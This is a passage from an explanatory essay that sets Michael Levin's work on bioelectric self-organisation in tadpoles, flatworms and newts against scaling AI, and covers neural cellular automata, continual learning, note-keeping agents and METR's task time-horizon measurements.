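In the tadpole experiment, Douglas Blackiston and Levin grafted eyes from donor tadpoles onto the trunks and tails of others whose own eyes they had removed. They then tested whether the animals could learn from what the new eyes detected. *A Second-Generation Device for Automated Training and Quantitative Behavior Analyses* describes this kind of test. Dim red light falls on half of a dish and bright blue light on the other. A computer tracks the tadpole and gives it a mild shock whenever it is in the red half. The pattern rotates 90 degrees every ten minutes, so a tadpole can't avoid shocks by staying still. A tadpole that can see should learn to stay in the blue half.

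About 20% of the animals could use their grafted eyes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Scientists Create Tadpoles That See from Their Tails* (2013). Science News' *Tadpoles with eyes in their tails see the light* reports that tail eyes worked only if their nerves reached the spinal cord, and that most grafts never made a connection. In a later experiment, the researchers gave tadpoles a drug that acts on serotonin receptors and encourages nerves to grow. *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning* reports that the number of shocks halved over training for the animals that learned and stayed the same for the others.

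A tadpole could pass the colour test without seeing shapes, since it only has to tell bright blue from dim red. The result is still impressive because the signal reached the brain by a route that tadpole brains did not evolve to use. One explanation is that the brain can learn from any signal that reliably predicts a shock, whichever nerve carries it. That would make the ability less mysterious, but it would still be useful to engineers.

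The second experiment used planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) put them in a solution of barium chloride, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes. The worms' heads quickly disintegrated, but worms that stayed in the solution grew new heads that barium did not harm. The team measured which genes had changed in activity and tested the explanation those changes suggested. Blocking chloride and calcium channels let ordinary heads survive barium from the start, while blocking another type of channel, TRPM, reversed the adaptation.

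Pezzulo and Levin count this as problem-solving because the worms had not encountered barium in their history and adjusted only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands. If the solution required changing ten genes out of 40,000, there would be about 10^39 possible sets of ten, far too many to try at random.

But the worms may not have searched for a solution. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, examined 12 barium-adapted worms individually. Compared with undisturbed worms, 132 of their 39,721 genes had changed in activity. Ten shared one pattern, and the other two may have had a second. If each worm had found its own solution, they would probably have varied more. The similarity fits better with a built-in response, in which cells detect a disturbed balance of charged atoms and adjust their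 channels and pumps until the balance recovers. The evidence can't settle the question, because the team sequenced only worms that had fully recovered. Sequencing also kills the worm, so nobody can track how one worm's gene activity changed as it adapted.

The new study also corrects the old one, which had not separated the effects of barium from those of growing a head. Worms that regrew from tail pieces in plain water differed from undisturbed worms in 1,853 genes, many more than the barium-adapted worms did.

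The newt experiment is much older. In the mid-twentieth century, the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts and salamanders with extra sets of chromosomes, which make cells larger. Doubling the number of chromosomes doubles the size of the cells, but BioNumbers' *Ratio between cell number in tetraploid and cell number in diploid salamander* records that the organs contain half as many cells and stay the same size. In cross-section, the wall of a newt's kidney tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells. When the cells are larger, fewer of them form the same tubule, and one of the very largest can curl round to enclose the channel by itself.

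Levin thinks the newt's body reaches the same result by switching from cooperation between cells to bending one cell's internal skeleton. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* gives a simpler explanation for the constant size. Signalling chemicals called morphogens spread out from a source and become weaker with distance, and cells develop according to the concentration they detect. The distances depend on how the chemicals diffuse, not on cell size, so a structure can stay the same length whether its cells are large or small. This explains the length of a leg better than it explains how one cell forms a tube.

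The fourth case has the weakest evidence. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, cites experiments in which a salamander's tail, grafted onto its flank, slowly turned into a limb. If the tissue rebuilt itself to suit its new position, it solved a problem that salamanders don't face in nature. But Stocum (1996), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing axial patterning in regenerating urodele limbs*, describes similar experiments in which biologists moved regeneration buds, the clumps of cells that regrow a limb, and wrongly concluded that the buds had adapted to their new positions. Nobody had marked the cells, so the biologists couldn't rule out that the host had absorbed the graft and then grown its own structure there. When later researchers could tell graft from host, they found that a wrist bud grafted onto a thigh still grew into a hand, and the thigh supplied the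 missing length in between. This doesn't refute the tail experiment, because a tail is not a limb bud, but it is a good reason to want marked cells in that experiment too.

### Electrical signals between cells

Levin argues that cells coordinate such work through bioelectric signalling. Every cell has a voltage across its membrane, because pumps move charged atoms in and out and channels let some of them leak back. Most cells also connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, small pores that pass electric current and some chemicals, so each cell's voltage depends partly on its neighbours' voltages. If a cell at −60 millivolts connects to a similar one at −20, both will tend to drift towards −40. Some channels and junctions also open or close according to the voltage, and this feedback can preserve a pattern after its original cause has gone. Levin (2023) points out in *Bioelectric networks*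 that nerve cells use the same components but signal in milliseconds, while growing tissues typically take hours.

Changing cells' voltage can change what a body builds. Levin's laboratory gave some cells in frog embryos genetic instructions for extra ion channels, which changed the cells' voltage to resemble the pattern that normally precedes an eye. The embryos grew eyes where frogs never have them. When only a few cells received the instructions, unaltered neighbouring cells helped form the lens, which reached its usual size. The voltage started a process that the cells could already carry out, without specifying the parts of an eye.

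In another experiment, researchers cut up flatworms and temporarily blocked their gap junctions with a drug. The Scientist reports that 72% regrew normally, 25% grew a head at each end and 3% didn't regrow. When they cut the two-headed worms again, without the drug, the pieces grew into two-headed worms, though their genes had not changed. Levin interprets this to mean that the body stores a target shape, which the drug had changed from one head to two.

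*Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that a similar treatment in another species caused some worms to regrow heads shaped like those of other flatworm species. The shape of the brain and the distribution of stem cells changed as well.

### Do cells have goals?

Levin uses the cognitive light cone, the extent of the largest goals a system can pursue, to describe what this signalling achieves. He draws it as a diagram with space on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis. A tick's cone is tiny because the tick senses only what is next to it and remembers and anticipates very little. A dog's cone reaches well into the past, but a dog can't be made to care about what happens in the next town or next month. A single cell maintains conditions over a few microns and minutes. Cells joined by gap junctions can maintain a limb,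 which is much larger than any of them and can outlast them all.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* proposes that small agents combine into larger ones through this widening of the cone. Cancer would be the reverse. A cell that loses electrical contact with its neighbours would go back to maintaining only itself, and the rest of the body would become its environment. If so, a change in voltage could start or prevent cancer without any change in genes. Levin cites tadpole experiments that support both predictions. Lowering the voltage difference across the membranes of certain cells made normal pigment cells behave like a spreading cancer, while raising it prevented tumours that human cancer genes would usually cause.

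These results are good evidence that voltage affects growth, but not that cells have goals in the ordinary sense. Levin uses "goal" to mean a state that a feedback loop acts to restore, as a thermostat returns a room to 20 degrees. The philosopher Fred Adams argued in 2018 that cognition requires states with meaning that help explain what the organism does, and that processing information and responding flexibly isn't enough. On that view, describing a salamander's cells as trying to form a limb is a metaphor.

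Local rules can also produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. Stocum explains regeneration by a rule that compares neighbouring cells. Suppose positions round a limb are numbered like hours on a clock, and an injury brings cells from positions 2 and 5 together. The cells divide, and their offspring take positions 3 and 4, because that is the shorter way round the clock from 2 to 5. Growth stops when every cell again has the right neighbours. Although the rule compares only neighbouring cells, it can restore a limb after many different injuries. In the experiment on flatworm heads, the researchers' simulation of interacting cells also reproduced the changes in head shape.

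Levin replies that scientists should judge a metaphor by whether it helps them predict and control things. His approach does well by that standard, since it led people to look for a target they could rewrite. But the same standard makes the cognitive light cone hard to use for comparing intelligence. The Voyager 1 space probe has kept its antenna pointed at Earth for decades and is now some 25 billion kilometres away, so its goal is much larger than a dog's when measured by distance and time. Pezzulo and Levin even allow that a sorting program might count as intelligent if each number moves by its own rule and the program can work around a faulty number. If "goal" covers all of this, then having goals can't distinguish organisms from current AI.

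### A picture that grows and heals

Engineers can test how far local rules go by building systems that have nothing else. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours'. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo, Eyvind Niklasson and Levin introduced the best-known version in 2020, in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. At each step:

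1. Every cell holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour and one its opacity, which also marks whether it is alive. The other 12 are hidden and have no fixed meaning, so cells can use them as signals.
2. The cell reads its own 16 numbers and measures how each of them changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the surrounding 3 × 3 square. That makes 48 numbers.
3. A network with about 8,000 parameters, identical in every cell, turns those 48 numbers into 16 changes.
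4. Each cell applies its changes with a probability of one half, so the cells don't depend on a shared clock.
5. The program resets a cell to zero if neither it nor any cell touching it is alive.

A much smaller example shows how a local rule can make something grow. Let each cell hold one number, with 1 for alive and 0 for empty. To measure the left-to-right gradient, a cell adds up the three cells on its right, counting the middle one twice, and subtracts the same sum for its left. A one-unit network then calculates:

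change = max(0, −gradient − 1 − own value)

The grid has three rows and four columns and is empty except for one living cell in the middle row. One update of that row gives:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the rows above and below, no gradient is lower than −1, so nothing changes there. The living cell has grown one step to the right. At the next update, the cell in column 4 will have a gradient of −2 and come alive. With random updating, an update may skip a cell, but the cell will come alive later.

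If someone erases the right-hand end of the line, it grows back, but a one-cell gap in the middle stays open because the living cells on either side cancel out and the gradient there is zero. On a wider grid, the line would also never stop growing. Training has to find a rule that stops growth in the right place and repairs every kind of damage.

Mordvintsev and colleagues started each run from a single living cell. After 64 to 96 steps, the training program compared the grid with a target picture, such as a lizard emoji 40 pixels across, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. The first automata grew the lizard but often kept changing until it swelled or fell apart. The team therefore also started runs from already-grown lizards, which taught the network to maintain the shape. One automaton trained this way could repair a good deal of damage, even though it had not been trained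 to do so. When the team also erased random circles during training, the automata learned to regrow large missing pieces.

The automaton organises itself only after training. During training, a central program uses the whole picture to correct the rule that every cell follows. Levin's side could fairly reply that evolution did something similar for newts by removing those whose cells followed bad rules. But the automaton can do far less with its rule than a newt can, since it grows one picture and usually has to be retrained to grow another.

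### Growing networks, solving puzzles and making data

Elias Najarro, Shyam Sudhakaran and Sebastian Risi applied the idea to neural networks themselves in 2023. A large model's designers fix its layout before training, whereas an animal's brain wires itself as it grows. The human genome is too small to list the connections between 86 billion neurons, so it must contain rules for forming those connections.

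Their neural developmental program starts with one neuron or a few. Each neuron holds a list of numbers and exchanges information with its connected neurons. One small network uses the result to determine whether the neuron produces another, and a second sets the strength of each connection. After several rounds of growth, the finished network attempts a task, and training favours programs that grow successful networks. The researchers tested the program on standard exercises such as balancing a pole on a moving cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. The networks it grew for these two exercises had only tens of neurons, and engineers have long solved both with ordinary networks of fixed layout. The experiment therefore shows that networks can be grown this way, but not yet that growing them works better than using a fixed layout.

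Cellular automata suit the ARC puzzles because both consist of coloured grids that change according to a rule. In 2024, Maxence Faldor and Antoine Cully reported that a simple automaton did better than GPT-4 on a one-dimensional version of the puzzles. In 2025, Etienne Guichard and colleagues tested automata on the original two-dimensional puzzles. They trained a new automaton on each puzzle's few examples, then ran it on the test grid. This method did about as well as GPT-4.5, which solved about 10% of the puzzles, and cost far less.

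That is remarkable for such small networks, which began each puzzle with no knowledge. But 10% was a low score even in 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on the harder second set. The automata probably do best when a puzzle's rule can spread from cell to cell, such as filling an enclosed area with colour. A rule such as "keep only the largest shape" requires comparing distant parts of the grid, which takes many steps of local signalling.

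In March 2026, a team at MIT that included Seungwook Han and Akarsh Kumar used neural cellular automata to help train language models. They generated patterns from many automata with random rules, turned the patterns into tokens, and trained a model to predict the tokens before it saw any text. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model could predict well only by working out the rule from the earlier part of the sequence.

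After training on 164 million of these tokens, the models learned language up to 1.6 times as fast and ended up predicting it up to 6% better. Starting with the automata helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text. The models also scored higher on some mathematics and programming tests.

This is one of the most practical uses of self-organising systems so far, and it supplements scaling. The language model gets easily generated practice at finding hidden rules, which may ease the shortage of text, but it doesn't grow or repair itself. The models were small by commercial standards, and nobody has shown whether the benefit would persist in a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens, which has many other chances to learn the same skill.

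The systems in this area are tiny compared with the models they might one day replace. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 20 million times as many as the automaton that grows a lizard. The small size is partly deliberate, since these researchers are looking for compact rules that build something complicated. But it also means nobody knows whether the approach would improve with scale as language models have.

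### Living neurons that play Pong

Another approach is to use real cells instead of imitating them. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues, mostly at the Australian company Cortical Labs, connected a dish of about 800,000 neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some neurons came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

Electrodes under the cells stimulated them at places and rates that depended on the ball's position. Activity in two other regions moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a short, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball, and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed. The design came from active inference, and Friston was a co-author. If neurons in a dish also act to reduce surprise, their activity should change to avoid the random stimulation.

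In 20-minute sessions, the cultures' rallies were longer on average after the first five minutes. Cultures that received no feedback didn't improve in the same way, which suggests that the feedback mattered. The improvement was small, and even the best cultures played poorly by human standards.

The argument that followed was mostly about the paper's title, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. In 2023, Fuat Balcı and a large group of other neuroscientists replied in the same journal that the experiment showed neither sentience nor intelligence. Kagan's team answered that they had defined sentience as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Many computer programs are sentient by that definition, so the critics were right that the word was misleading. The longer rallies are still evidence that the neurons adapted,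 but they don't show that the neurons experienced anything.

In 2024, Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues, including Kagan, compared the cultures with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. When both had the same amount of play, the neurons improved more. This supports the biological camp's claim that living tissue needs little experience to learn. But the algorithms started from random parameters, and researchers already knew that such algorithms learn slowly. With much more practice, they play Pong extremely well, while nobody has shown the cultures doing so. A fairer modern opponent would be a pretrained model such as GPT-6 Astra, which learns unfamiliar games in few actions, although its pretraining used vastly more data than the neurons received. Cortical Labs sells computers that contain living neurons, so it has an interest in the result.

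### Organisation inside and among large models

Supporters of scaling can reply that large models organise themselves too. Engineers choose a network's layout and its training goal, but they don't assign jobs to its parts. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, components that form without anyone designing them. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalgleish" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalgleish" the next time it reaches "Mrs". In the models the team studied, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text.

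Large models also develop order that nobody planned, so a lack of it can't be what holds them back, if anything does. But their order differs from a newt's. Training produces it by adjusting the whole network to reduce a single measure of error, and the structure is fixed once training ends. If someone deletes an induction head from a trained model, other components may partly compensate, but the model doesn't grow a replacement.

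Language models can also work in groups. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which one agent splits up a question, gives the parts to several others that search at the same time, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's own research test, the system did 90% better than a single agent, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Unlike a growing embryo, it relies on a central manager.

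Yubin Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of organisation in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). On financial analysis, which is easy to split into parts, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Agents that worked without communicating were especially prone to multiplying errors.

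Those isolated agents are a poor model of a body, where cells exchange signals all the time. Teams whose members communicated without a coordinator are a closer match. On one task, navigating changing websites, these teams improved on a single agent by 9.2%, compared with 0.2% for teams with a coordinator. Every member was a large language model, so even where local cooperation helped, it relied on parts that scaling had already made capable.

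## Learning continually after training

Animals learn throughout their lives, but a language model's parameters, or weights, normally stop changing before its public release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is looking up text it saved in a separate database. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for learning that continues after training without destroying older skills. Sutton finds it odd that they need the term, saying "All learning is continual" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the founders of Oak Lab.

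Companies have practical reasons to freeze the weights. One model serves millions of people, so if it learned from all of them, it could reveal one user's secrets to another, and malicious users could train it to produce racist output. The computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos in 2026 that safety tests might no longer be valid once a model has changed. Continual learning also faces two technical obstacles, catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, and loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn.

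### How new learning overwrites old

Suppose a tiny network predicts café bills using two weights, the price of a coffee and the price of a cake. Both start at $0. In its first task, it learns that a coffee and a cake together cost $10. Nothing shows which weight is too low, so training raises both equally. In its second task, it learns that a coffee alone costs $2, and training changes only the coffee weight.

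| | Coffee weight | Cake weight | Predicted bill for both | Predicted bill for coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first task | $5 | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| After the second task | $2 | $5 | $7 | $2 |
| Weights that fit both tasks | $2 | $8 | $10 | $2 |

The network could store both facts, but it forgets the first because training on the second doesn't penalise forgetting. If training alternates between the two bills, the error on the first shrinks from $3 to $1.50, then to $0.75, and so on towards zero. This remedy, called replay, also works in large networks, but developers have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again.

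### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that keeping the old data doesn't prevent loss of plasticity.

In their main experiment, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of photograph, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples. It then moved on to another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks didn't get harder, and the team never tested the network on old ones, so a falling score meant it was getting worse at learning. Its accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

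In another experiment, a network was trained on pictures of five kinds of object, then given five more kinds at a time until it had 100, with all the old pictures still in its training data. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds the network did worse than a new one trained from scratch on the same pictures, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. A simulated robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did worst. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed.

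Inside these networks, many units (artificial neurons) had gone silent or become near-copies of one another. A network starts with random weights, which give its units variety, and long training seems to use that variety up. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, which is the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while a silent unit contributes 0.
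2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest score.
3. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the new unit from another reset until the unit has had time to become useful.

The method resets units rarely, replacing about one every 200 training steps in a layer of 512. That was enough to eliminate the loss in the 100-object experiment, and it gave the best results on the photograph pairs. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, the method also kept the robot improving.

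Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a continual source of randomness. Their results leave some doubt about this, because the penalty on large weights, an old technique that involves no randomness, also kept the network improving over at least 5,000 photograph tasks. Their networks were also small, because a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much. In a side experiment on handwritten digits, bigger networks lost less plasticity but still lost some.

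Sutton now says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The 2024 experiments don't show that, because they measured how well networks learned new things, not how well they kept old ones without replay.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his co-founder Khurram Javed would want agents to keep learning even if retraining were free. Their big world hypothesis is that the world is always far more complex than any agent or simulator. What an agent stores is therefore an approximation that has to keep changing as the agent's situation changes.

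Suppose a journey takes 20 minutes in summer and 40 in winter, and a driver can remember only one number for it. If that number can never change, the best choice is 30, which is always wrong by 10 minutes. A driver who keeps updating the number will be right for most of the year. A driver with more memory could store a time for each season, but roadworks, school holidays and a new bridge would also change the journey time. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* goes further and treats every agent as limited, whatever its capacity, because the agent is itself part of the world.

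Taken literally, the hypothesis is hard to deny, but it doesn't imply that the change must be in the weights. A driver with a poor memory, for example, could keep the current journey time on paper.

### Sutton's design for an agent that never stops learning

Sutton calls his design OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until one reaches the door. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps, which the agent would repeat throughout its life. A household robot that earns reward for serving tea might go through them like this:

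1. **Features.** The robot combines what it senses into a new feature, such as "the kettle is hot".
2. **Subproblems.** It sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. **Options.** It learns a way of behaving that heats the kettle, and when to stop.
4. **Models.** It learns to predict what follows from the whole option, including where it will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way.
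5. **Planning.** It strings these predictions together, so it can consider heating the kettle and then fetching a cup without planning every movement of its arm.

The agent builds more abstract features from those that prove useful in planning. It also adjusts a separate learning rate for each weight based on experience. In principle, weights that hold reliable knowledge could then change slowly while others change fast, which might reduce forgetting.

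Sutton wants world models to work at a high level. In a July 2026 talk reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026), he said a model should be able to answer a question like "If I take this job, will I be happy?", and he criticised world models that only simulate low-level physics.

Nobody has shown a full working version of OaK. Sutton said in the same talk that he can't build it yet, and that AGI might take 5, 10 or 20 years. Some steps depend on reliable continual learning in deep networks, which is the problem OaK is supposed to help solve. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab is in its earliest stages and wants its algorithms to learn without storing or replaying data. That would save computation but rule out replay, the usual remedy for forgetting.

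### How animals keep what they know

Brains may also rely on replay. When a rat sleeps, its place cells repeat sequences from the day's journeys. Many neuroscientists think this helps the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly, pass them to the neocortex, which changes more slowly.

Pezzulo and Levin emphasise that animals keep their abilities while the parts that support them change. People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, in light of their current needs. The place cells that make up a rat's map of a familiar room change over time. Some insects keep memories through metamorphosis, when much of the brain is reorganised. In 2008, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported that moths avoided a smell they had learned as caterpillars to associate with shocks.

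This flexibility has a price, since a memory that changes at each recall can become false. A database doesn't have that problem.

### Can text do the work of learning?

A frozen model's behavior changes with its input. If its notes list a coffee at $2 and a cake at $8, it can get both café bills right without any training. Developers therefore give models long contexts, some of which hold one or two million tokens of earlier work, and add retrieval, which searches a larger store and inserts relevant passages. Agents can also keep notes for later sessions. When too much has changed, developers can retrain the model or release a new one.

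Some people think this will be enough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning may be easier than it seems. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) suggests training models to take better notes, by rewarding a model when later copies do well using its notes and penalising it when the notes are long.

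But contexts fill up quickly. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second will fill a million-token context in under six hours and write about 30 million tokens in a week, so it has to decide what to leave out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a more basic objection. He asks readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away, and giving written advice to the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the advice became.

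A compromise is to let only part of the network keep learning. In November 2025, Google researchers presented Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds. Fast weights respond to new information at once, while slow weights preserve older knowledge. Their model, HOPE, beat standard language models on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said HOPE probably just forgets a little less. The tests also didn't cover learning new skills in realistic settings. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) goes further in one respect by training a model to choose where in its own weights to write each new text, without replay or retrieval.

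### How well notes and long contexts work

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether strong models improve with experience in six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and earns more for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change. The benchmark compares each system with a copy of itself that starts every question afresh:

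gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it therefore has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, the best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. The same model scored 18.2% when it kept notes instead. Dedicated memory systems mostly did no better than plain context, and agents often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback. The tested models are no longer the best available, and the study didn't test weight updates, so the low scores don't show that updating the weights would have worked better.

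Agents that learn by keeping notes can also forget. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, gave an agent 50 tasks in which it had to ask users for missing details, followed by 50 in which needless questions counted against it. One method, GEPA, rewrote the agent's instructions and raised its accuracy on the first kind of task by 15.5 percentage points, but the agent had lost 13 of those points by the end of the second batch. Across four such sequences, the three methods tested finished only 1.4 to 3.7 points above the starting agent on average. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) found that agents that had rewritten their harness for a second programming benchmark could then solve almost nothing on the first.

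Freezing the weights doesn't prevent forgetting if an agent keeps overwriting a shared set of instructions. In principle, this is easier to fix than forgetting in weights because the agent can keep the old instructions in a separate file, though it still has to open that file when the instructions are needed.

### Notes compared with weight updates

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. When the model learned three unrelated tasks in a row, only SDFT left all three scores at or above their starting points. SDFT updates the model's weights by training it on new material while pulling it towards its own earlier answers.

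The same caution was harmful when facts changed. As the model learned monthly changes to Wikipedia, SDFT's score on facts that had stayed the same fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged ones also fell, from 0.32 to 0.26, and no method was best on every test.

The clearest result in favour of weight updates comes from *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026). The study gave a model with 9 billion parameters a stream of 200 problems based on 25 ARC puzzles. Each puzzle came back several times with a new grid, so the model could reuse the rule but not the answer. The model incurred a penalty for every example it requested and every wrong attempt. The study then measured how much the model's experience reduced these penalties on the same 25 puzzles with new grids, and on 100 puzzles it had not seen.

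| What the model kept | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Every example it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| A stronger model's notes, with expert advice for both | 34% | None measurable |
| Weights trained on a stronger model's replies | 57% | 29% |

Stored programs were best for familiar puzzles, but only the trained weights helped with new ones. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both used the same stronger model as the teacher. Training raised the number of new puzzles the small model solved from 18 to about 50. Part of that gain came from learning to use the harness, since the untrained model solved 31 without one.

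Some of the failures had more to do with the software than with the notes themselves. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but its harness showed it only six entries at a time, and the right rule was among them on 40 of 154 occasions. When told to write, test and reuse programs, it saved 74% on familiar puzzles. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, saved 62% to 72% with the same advice. Neither model saved a measurable amount on new puzzles.

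The result supports Sutton's view less than it appears to, because the small model learned by imitating a stronger one, and the most capable agents have no stronger model to imitate. The team's attempts to train the small model without a teacher failed.

### What would show that the substitutes fall short

A better test would give three copies of one leading model the same work for several months in an unfamiliar setting, such as a company with its own software and habits. The first would update its weights as it worked. The second would keep its weights fixed but have the best available notes, retrieval and context, and training in how to use them. The third would be retrained periodically. All three would have the same budget, and the work would have to produce far more text than fits in the model's context window.

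The most informative measure would be performance on new problems that share hidden patterns with the old ones, because a good system for storing and retrieving notes can handle repeated problems. If the copy that updates its weights pulls further ahead as experience accumulates, and better notes don't close the gap, then notes are not an adequate substitute for updating weights. Retraining would also be inadequate if the copy that relied on it repeatedly needed to learn things before its next update. If the gap instead shrinks with each stronger model, then Lambert is probably right that scaling can provide most of the benefits of continual learning.

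## Autonomy: long unsupervised work and where goals come from

A comparison that ran for months would need agents that can work that long with little help. Current agents come much closer to this than those of 2025 did, and people who expect scaling to succeed often cite this progress as evidence of growing autonomy. They mean autonomy in execution, which is working for long periods without help towards a goal that someone else has set. Biological critics are mostly unmoved because they mean autonomy in goals, which is generating and maintaining one's own. A builder may work on a house for six months with little supervision but still follow the client's plans. A newborn baby can hardly do anything for itself, yet nobody had to give it the goal of getting milk.

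### How long a task can an AI finish?

The usual measure of autonomy in execution is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. The model may take far less time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for 12 hours.

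Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the method. METR times skilled people on each task, and each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls off, the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

For a model with a horizon of 12 hours, and with k set to 1 for simplicity, it predicts:

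| Time a human expert needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 99% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 20% |

Someone who wants to leave an agent alone needs better than an even chance of success. On this curve, a user who needs 99% reliability can only hand over tasks of about seven minutes, although that figure is so far out on the curve that a few faulty tasks could change it a lot.

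*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* puts the horizon of GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes and o3 nearly two hours, both in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached around 12 hours in early 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. At the faster rate, the horizon would have grown from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 57 hours by November, though this is an extrapolation.

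Horizons this long are hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so there was little to test the best models against. The margins of error are also wide. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* objects that they overlap substantially even for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, although the newer model was obviously better.

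A bigger problem is that the original tasks all came from software engineering and research. Kwa's team rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible, whether each attempt uses up something scarce, and whether success is hard to judge. On messier tasks, the models' success rate fell more than people's did. Most of these kinds of messiness are common in ordinary life.

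METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that judgement lags behind coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff rated none of the designs as clearly useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No program can check either kind of work, so reinforcement learning has had much less feedback to learn from than in coding.

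### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

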